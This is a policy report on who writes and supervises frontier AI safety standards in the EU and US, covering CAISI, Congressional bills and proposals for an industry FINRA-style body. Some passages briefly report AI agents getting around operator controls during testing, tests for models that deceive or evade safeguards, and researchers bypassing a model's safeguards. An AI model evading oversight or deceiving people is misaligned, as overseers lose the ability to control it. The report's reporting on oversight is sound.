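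Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a broader version of this objection in a July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards have legal effects and touch on fundamental rights, so their drafting should be as open as other EU lawmaking. It also called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

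The Commission replied that it didn't know the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each person, and CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identities or employers. The Commission also argued that writing these standards requires industry expertise and that companies are the standards' main users.

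On the balance of JTC 21's membership, the Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the idea that large companies fill the committee, but it is not very strong. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which was part of the complaint. The number of experts also doesn't show who has the time to write the drafts.

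Civil society has some real positions in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, including AI.

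The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, and noted its efforts to involve civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

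The Commission can judge whether a finished standard meets the AI Act without knowing who wrote each clause, but outsiders can't tell whether a company steered the committee towards a test that its own product passes. Publishing committee members' affiliations would take little effort and would help them find out.

But openness wouldn't settle who should make the choice. In the American debate, NTIA said the law should set the limit and the standards body should provide the measurements. The AI Act mostly doesn't set limits. It requires companies to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", without giving a number. If JTC 21 avoids the question because it is political, the decision goes first to the company selling the software rather than back to Parliament.

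### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act set a much shorter timetable for general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, too soon for CEN and CENELEC to write standards. All of these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

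The AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and national governments took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and released the final version on 10 July 2025. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which some civil society groups criticised as privileged access.

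The work took a little over nine months from the opening meeting. It finished about ten weeks late, but was still roughly four times as fast as the work on EN 18286. The main reason for the speed is probably that the participants had no vote. As at NIST, the drafters listened to objections and then decided what to write.

The AI Office then assessed the text with the AI Board, which represents the member states. They found it adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. If they had rejected it, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

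Just over two dozen companies had signed by then, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

Signing the Code has a limited legal benefit. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

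The AI Office has a larger role here than with high-risk standards. It organised the drafting, helped assess the result and now supervises the companies. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

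If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then require a company to reduce the risks or withdraw the model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the office. The panel can warn the office about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk, advise on which models to classify that way, and help develop evaluation methods. It cannot make rules or impose penalties.

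### The proposal for an evaluation taskforce

The Act requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models, but it doesn't specify how to do an evaluation well. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a permanent group of independent researchers to fill this gap. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) They wanted its standards to promote four qualities, which are easy to see in the biological test with novices:

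- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the experiment itself. The test needs enough novices, and the groups with and without the model should be comparable.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to the world outside. A test that leaves the safeguards on may reveal little about someone who knows how to remove them.
- **Reproducibility:** another team using the same materials and methods gets a consistent result.
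- **Portability:** other organisations can run the test on their own equipment without rebuilding it.

The taskforce would publish updated standards about once a year. It would approve outside evaluators, review them regularly, and audit the methods and results of evaluations by companies and by the AI Office. Developers would commit to giving the taskforce access to their models, including versions without safeguards.

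Paskov and colleagues suggested placing the taskforce in either the scientific panel or the advisory forum. The panel's members can't work for AI companies, so the taskforce would be more independent there. The forum would allow industry experts to join and has a permanent seat for CEN, which would give the taskforce better contacts with companies and formal standards bodies. In either place, it would be close to a regulator that could act on its findings.

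The paper warns that the taskforce might not be able to match industry salaries and that its procedures might be too slow. Its standards could also discourage new evaluators from entering the field, or make people think the risks were under control when they weren't. Another problem is that, under the plan, one body would write the standards, approve the evaluators and audit the results, so the people best placed to notice a bad standard would be the ones who wrote it.

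The EU doesn't appear to have created the taskforce by December 2026, but parts of the idea have survived. The Code's safety chapter commits companies to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which are three of the four qualities. The chairs may have drawn on the paper, but these ideas are common in experimental science and could have come from elsewhere. The law also tasks the scientific panel with helping to develop evaluation methods. The most ambitious part of the plan was approving outside evaluators. The EU has no equivalent for general-purpose models, and companies generally choose their own evaluators under the Code.

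## Should AI standards be written inside government?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small team at NIST in the Commerce Department, already does some of this work inside the US government. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025.

By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with an order from Trump that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports both changes). A House bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore its old initials.

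CAISI depends on companies to give it access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware every major US frontier developer was then taking part. By that point CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

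The centre also writes guidance. In October 2026, it and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. One is to confirm that the agent has been contained before letting it resume work. The work took about five months, starting from a NIST workshop on the subject in May.

In the same month, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got half the questions right, and that the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

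NIST writes guidance and has no power to regulate. It can recommend that a company contain a runaway agent, but it can't demand proof, order a pause or impose a fine. CAISI can't make a company submit a model for testing, or stop it from releasing one that does badly. As with INPO, this lack of power may make companies more candid. But CAISI is in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. In June 2026 BIS used those controls against one of the companies whose models CAISI tests.

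### The June order and the two interventions

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created reviews of new models. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention CAISI, though the centre might have seemed the obvious choice to run the reviews. The order includes NIST only among the agencies to consult.

The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so it would not include the biological test.

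The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order cites no such power.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

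Amazon researchers had reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

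Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations. Anthropic and officials negotiated these terms in private. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so the next company has no published rule to follow.

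OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. The company objected to making this "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). In remarks that PYMNTS repeated, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and complained that the government had hired no experts to prepare for them.

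### A testing framework that stays secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but didn't release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October officials replied that they would withhold all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

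The secrecy makes it hard to tell even which models the framework covers, one of the questions Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. This seems about right after June, because a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's best model is in a weak position to refuse a request for early access.

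Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret. Publishing them risks the tuning that worries Hassabis, and a published hacking test might help attackers. Officials have less reason to hide the level that triggers a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published such levels in its export rules. Companies could look up the encryption strength or processor speed at which the rules applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For the biological test, officials could announce how much a model may raise a novice's chance of success before they step in, but keep the tasks secret.

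### What Congress has proposed

The executive branch created CAISI. Congress funds it, with up to $10 million for 2026, but has never passed a law establishing it, so a commerce secretary could presumably close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Three proposals from 2026 would give government standards a firmer basis.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act | Cantwell framework |
|---|---|---|---|
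| Who writes the standards? | CAISI, supporting NIST's laboratories | CAISI | NIST |
| What must developers do? | Nothing; testing and standards are voluntary | Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire a licensed verifier | Pass independent audits against federal safeguards before release |
| Status | The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June | A discussion draft of 4 June, still a draft later that month | A policy outline of 7 October |

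H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is the most modest proposal. It would keep CAISI inside NIST and deny its director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The committee approved the bill unanimously but left the funding level unsettled, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment and said the right figure should be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

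One clause is meant to protect companies that cooperate. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using the information a developer gives CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. This would encourage openness, but the bill doesn't make clear whether the results of CAISI's own tests on a model that a company lent it would count as the company's information. If they did, and the biological test produced alarming results, regulators might be unable to use the best evidence that the model was dangerous.

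The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further. It would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and private verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI's standards would remain voluntary, but it would become partly an oversight body, because it would license the verifiers who audit the companies and could revoke a licence if a verifier used obsolete methods. The sponsors published the draft to collect comments and didn't say when they would introduce it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

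Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and auditors would check that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model. Writing enforced rules would change NIST's role considerably. MeriTalk reported that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing any comprehensive AI package.

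Smaller bills keep adding to NIST's workload. Two House members introduced one on 22 October that would have NIST develop voluntary standards for protecting models from foreign copying, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Secrets and commercial interests

Government testers can use knowledge that companies lack. An AI developer can check whether its model repeats what is in a virology textbook, but it may not know at which steps past weapons programmes failed. The NSA presumably knows about software flaws that it would never describe to a private standards committee. For this reason, H.R. 9363 would let CAISI run classified evaluations.

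The need to keep test questions away from models is a weaker argument for writing standards inside government, because private organisations can do that too. Scale held back DualChem's data so that no model could have been exposed to it, and NIST is doing something similar with a testing programme that grades models on its own exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

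CAISI also has no model to sell, but it still relies on people with commercial interests. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that DualChem favours Meta, but a government partnership still needs rules on conflicts of interest. H.R. 9363 would require CAISI to consult AI developers, but not independent scientists or the public, before publishing any standard. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* page lists two endorsers, one of which is a technology trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council.

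### Political control

The events of 2026 provide a lot of evidence for the main objection to writing standards inside government. CAISI's director lost the job in April within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has filled in since. The centre then stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, adds that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

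That last detail comes from two anonymous former officials. Some people favour the idea because a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money. Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed a favoured company, or exaggerate one about a company it disliked. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was fighting that designation in court when Commerce shut its models down. The dispute doesn't prove that the shutdown was political, but a public test result would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

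Supporters of a government body can argue that it is at least accountable to the public. Members of Congress can question CAISI's officials, and Protect Democracy could sue the White House over its records, which it couldn't have done with an industry association. So far neither effort has produced much. A private body wouldn't necessarily escape politics either, since chairs of the PCAOB, which is private, have been dismissed.

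H.R. 9363 would solve only part of this problem. It would make CAISI harder to abolish for the five years before the law expired. But it gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, and it lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations. Requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of every evaluation, with secret details removed, would probably make it more independent.

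### Pay, speed and the British comparison

CAISI's $10 million budget is very small for the job. Even if all of it went to staff costing $250,000 each, it would cover only 40 people and leave nothing for computers. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the US vice president, who earns a little under $300,000, but leading AI researchers can earn many times that in industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the centre under Biden, now works for Anthropic.

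Government work on standards can be fast. Agencies completed the secret framework within the 60 days Trump gave them, and an ISO committee could not produce the incident practices in CAISI's five months. Testing could easily become the bottleneck, however, if every new model needed a review and CAISI had only a few dozen people to do it.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a body like CAISI can do with more money. ABC News puts its budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. The government created it in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, sometimes before release, publishes research, and gives away its evaluation software. Like CAISI, it can't block a model or compel a company to cooperate.

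The two institutes used to work closely together. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. British ministers are in charge of their institute, as Lutnick is of CAISI, and they too removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The British institute has kept publishing, which suggests that work inside a government department doesn't have to be secret. The comparison can't show how the institute would behave if it found something ministers badly wanted to hide.

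### Amodei's agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei calls for a government body with far more power than CAISI. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei now argues that the risks have become clear enough to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain level of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the results were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

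The testers could work for a federal agency similar to the FAA, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei explains more clearly who should be able to stop a model than who should write the tests.

The accompanying policy paper from Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Most start-ups would therefore be exempt, which partly answers a worry about capture in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that start-ups would struggle with a certification process that Google and Anthropic could easily afford. A small company with a dangerous model might also be exempt, and Anthropic suggests adding a threshold for capabilities later.

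The paper is more cautious than the comparison with the FAA implies. It presents the power to block models as a set of options, and accepts that governments might start with something lighter. It also proposes limits on the agency:

- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe.
- It would have to ask a court to impose a penalty or restriction. In an emergency it could act provisionally, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it.
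- It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike.

Anthropic has an interest in such limits, but they would have improved the government's handling of Fable 5. Commerce would have had to name a violation, explain to a judge why Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models that could reportedly do the same things, and defend its evidence. It could still have acted the same evening if the threat was real.

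The drawback of the first limit is that the agency couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists ran the biological test and found a danger that the company's chosen evaluator had missed, the agency would have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or hadn't had enough time or access. Anthropic also wants the government to build its own ability to evaluate models, perhaps eventually replacing private evaluators. The agency would then be acting on its own assessment, and the courts would be the main check on it.

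David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dismissed the idea as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which wouldn't adopt the same rules, caught up (Fortune (2026)). In May 2026 CAISI judged one leading Chinese model to be about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged another to be about level with an American model released six months earlier. A month's wait would use up a noticeable part of the American lead. But American companies already wait without an agency. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent two weeks in restricted release. A law could set a deadline for each review, and companies would at least know what they were waiting for.

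## Should AI companies have an industry body supervised by government?

In July, Demis Hassabis published a plan under which AI companies would pay for a private body to test their models, and the government would supervise that body. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's proposed agency, but according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), he thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to having the government regulate frontier models directly.

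### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis modelled the body on FINRA and wants its board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said independent members should hold a majority and suggested appointing winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading researchers and run large-scale tests. He didn't name the federal agency that would supervise it.

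The body would start by choosing benchmarks and setting a threshold score on each. Any model that reached those scores would count as a frontier model, regardless of which country it came from or whether its developer let people download it. Other models would be exempt, which should spare most start-ups and universities.

Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them would become compulsory. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, including signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, which would be updated about every quarter, but the body would eventually write its own. It would also encourage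 developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

Hassabis didn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory, who could call for a slowdown, or whether a company could refuse to take part in one. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

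The benchmarks also create a conflict of interest. By using them to decide which models count as frontier models, the body would also decide which companies it regulates, and the companies paying for it would have an interest in where it set the threshold.

### How the government's version stalled

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials, and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Six days after he published his plan, Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. Bessent's version would report to the SEC. It would also let Wall Street firms help set the safety standards, because those firms worried about AI-driven cyberattacks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it.

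It was still unclear which tests the new body would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a public company at the time, so the SEC lacked its usual reasons to supervise them.

A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers then circulated inside the administration. By late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump separately. They worried about who would be chosen for the body and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful framework overall" weeks earlier.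 Trump didn't agree to set up the body.

All three had commercial reasons to object. Meta and xAI compete with the companies they named, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models. But smaller developers had a similar worry. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

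Objections from Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk helped to stop the government-supervised body, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with their own body without the government. The three companies would have more control over it than over the supervised one.

### Does the Standards Authority exist yet?

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan reported on 28 September that they had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The companies hadn't set out what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

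The original reporting described only a plan for the authority. Some news aggregators have since said it has launched, but no major news outlet appears to have reported a launch by early December 2026. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind. The National reports that he intends to spend more time on policy.

### The accord that the White House chose

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk, who had opposed the supervised body, all signed. The companies promised four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

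1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

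A company would therefore have to watch for biological dangers, and an outsider would check how well it did so. But the accord does not specify what result would require a company to hold back a model.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is staying with self-regulation for now.

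The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility, particularly that companies can choose auditors who don't have a government licence. It also finds gaps in the accord. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company's controls are "robust", the accord's term. A new developer that never signed has no obligations under it, and smaller companies have no say in practices that courts may later treat as the industry's standard of care.

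Cato also points out that the accord puts no limits on the government. A company that broke its promises might face a lawsuit, a fine or export controls like those on Fable 5, and a good audit might not protect it. The lack of a regulator with defined powers therefore leaves the companies exposed as well as the public.

The Standards Authority could eventually supply common standards and certify the auditors, but it would probably be set up too late for the December and January deadlines that the signatories have since accepted. Meta and xAI might also refuse to follow standards written by a body that their rivals run.

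### Two designs for a supervised body

Mark Thomas published the two most detailed plans for a supervised body on the legal website Lawfare. The first, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), appeared in April, before either Google or Hassabis proposed something similar.

Thomas's argument for such a body starts with competition. A company that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later, and may lose customers and then investors. The main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". If the law made every frontier developer join one body and follow its rules, being careful would no longer put a company behind its competitors.

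By July, in Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the design had changed in several ways:

| | April design | July design |
|---|---|---|
| The private body | The Frontier Model Forum, with new legal powers | A non-profit, which developers could start voluntarily |
| Who must join | Companies above set levels of computing, revenue or research spending | US developers of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations |
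| Supervisor | A new agency, leaving CAISI to carry on separately | An agency built from part of CAISI |
| Rules | Major rules need approval; minor changes take effect at once | The supervisor approves every new rule and can write its own |
| Sanctions | The body can suspend a model, fine a company or bar it | The body imposes lighter sanctions; the supervisor handles major violations |

**Membership.** Thomas would at first use training compute to decide which companies are members, because it is easy to apply. But training compute doesn't measure what a model can do, and a developer with an efficient method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The supervisor could therefore bring in companies case by case, and would later replace the threshold with a test of capabilities. Unlike Hassabis, Thomas would not let the private body decide who is covered, because existing members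 would have an incentive to draw the line in their own favour. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them.

**Choice of supervisor.** The SEC has the most experience supervising bodies like this, but it lacks people who can judge biological or hacking tests and the security arrangements for secret tests. A new agency could take years to set up. The Energy Department has no regulatory culture, in Thomas's view, and the Treasury has too little technical expertise. The Commerce Department tends to favour industry, but it already has CAISI. Thomas would move CAISI's model testing and its coordination with other agencies out of NIST and build a regulator around them. NIST would keep voluntary standards.

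**Rule approval.** Thomas would give the supervisor both FERC's power to order a standard and the SEC's power to write one. The supervisor could ask the industry body for a rule by a legal deadline, and write one itself if the response was inadequate. It would have to give reasons, stay within subjects listed in the law and defend its decisions in court, to stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting.

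Requiring the supervisor to approve every new rule could slow the body down. In April, Thomas wanted benchmark updates to use FINRA's faster route, but the July article doesn't repeat this. A law could instead require companies to pass the body's current test and let the supervisor approve the method for updating it rather than each update.

**Sanctions.** The April article gives an example similar to the biological test. A model scores above a set level on a benchmark for biological risk, so its developer must submit further safety results before releasing it. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to reduce the danger or withhold the model. If the developer releases it anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body does nothing, the agency can go to court.

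The July design adds examiners who would check a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They would be separate from the people who write the tests. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixes the problem. A company could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

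Thomas admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency most of the same advantages, including industry funding and higher pay. But Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year each, and Congress doesn't write laws that let civil servants earn that much. This argument for a private body is more political than technical, though CAISI's budget suggests that Thomas is right about Congress.

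### How far does the comparison with brokers hold?

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. When FINRA expels a brokerage, the customers can go to one of thousands of others, but barring a leading AI developer could remove a product that millions of people, and perhaps the government itself, relied on. The developer might therefore reasonably doubt that anyone would bar it.

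A small group has advantages. Thomas argues that the SEC struggles to follow rule changes from many organisations, and that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. A supervisor of AI companies could examine every member closely. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals inspected. They may, but a dozen companies that deal with each other constantly could also learn to be lenient with one another.

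A bigger difference is that AI risks are harder to measure. Brokerage rules mostly concern harms that people already understand, such as theft or bad advice, and an examiner can look for them in a client's account. There is no long record of AI-assisted attacks to check the biological test against. A bad test could keep a safe model off the market or, worse, reassure people about a dangerous one.

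Hassabis's suggestion to start voluntarily is a sensible response to this. Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, almost 50 years after the Securities Exchange Act, and AI policymakers are unlikely to have that long.

Some AI tests also depend on national security secrets, while examining brokers requires few of them. Hassabis would have the private body work with government agencies and laboratories on those tests. That may be the only practical answer, but it means the government would still do much of the most important testing.

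The SEC knows enough about brokers to notice when a FINRA rule is weak, but if it supervised an AI body, its staff would probably have to rely on the body's own account of why it had changed a biological test. The FAA relied on Boeing in a similar way for the 737 MAX. Congress could write a law giving a different agency authority over the AI body. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority over self-regulatory organisations, but FERC supervises NERC under a different law.

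CAISI would understand the tests better, but it would need far more money. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, about 130 times CAISI's. An AI industry body that could afford the best engineers could easily overwhelm a supervisor of CAISI's present size.

Critics can also point to FINRA's enforcement record. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it may be inclined to see problems, but it worked from public information about complaints and penalties. A former FINRA enforcement chief has complained that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. AI developers spend billions on a model, so fines of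 that size would deter them even less.

Some critics would still give such a body a limited role. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues that it could be part of AI regulation but never a substitute for public oversight. Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy takes a fairly similar position in the Washington Examiner article, a conservative defence of the idea. He wants the government to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action, but a federal agency would make the final decision on whether a company could release a model. Any compulsory system would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, which would give lawmakers a chance to close a body that had become a cartel.

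### One body or several?

In a separate article, the Cato Institute predicts that a FINRA for AI would gradually become a government agency. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges mostly govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. When self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC more power, and a 1975 law let it review and change more of the private bodies' rules.

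Cato accepts that some of this was justified but sees a dilemma for AI. A private body that can keep a company out of the market needs close supervision, partly for constitutional reasons, but that supervision brings the approvals and appeals that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

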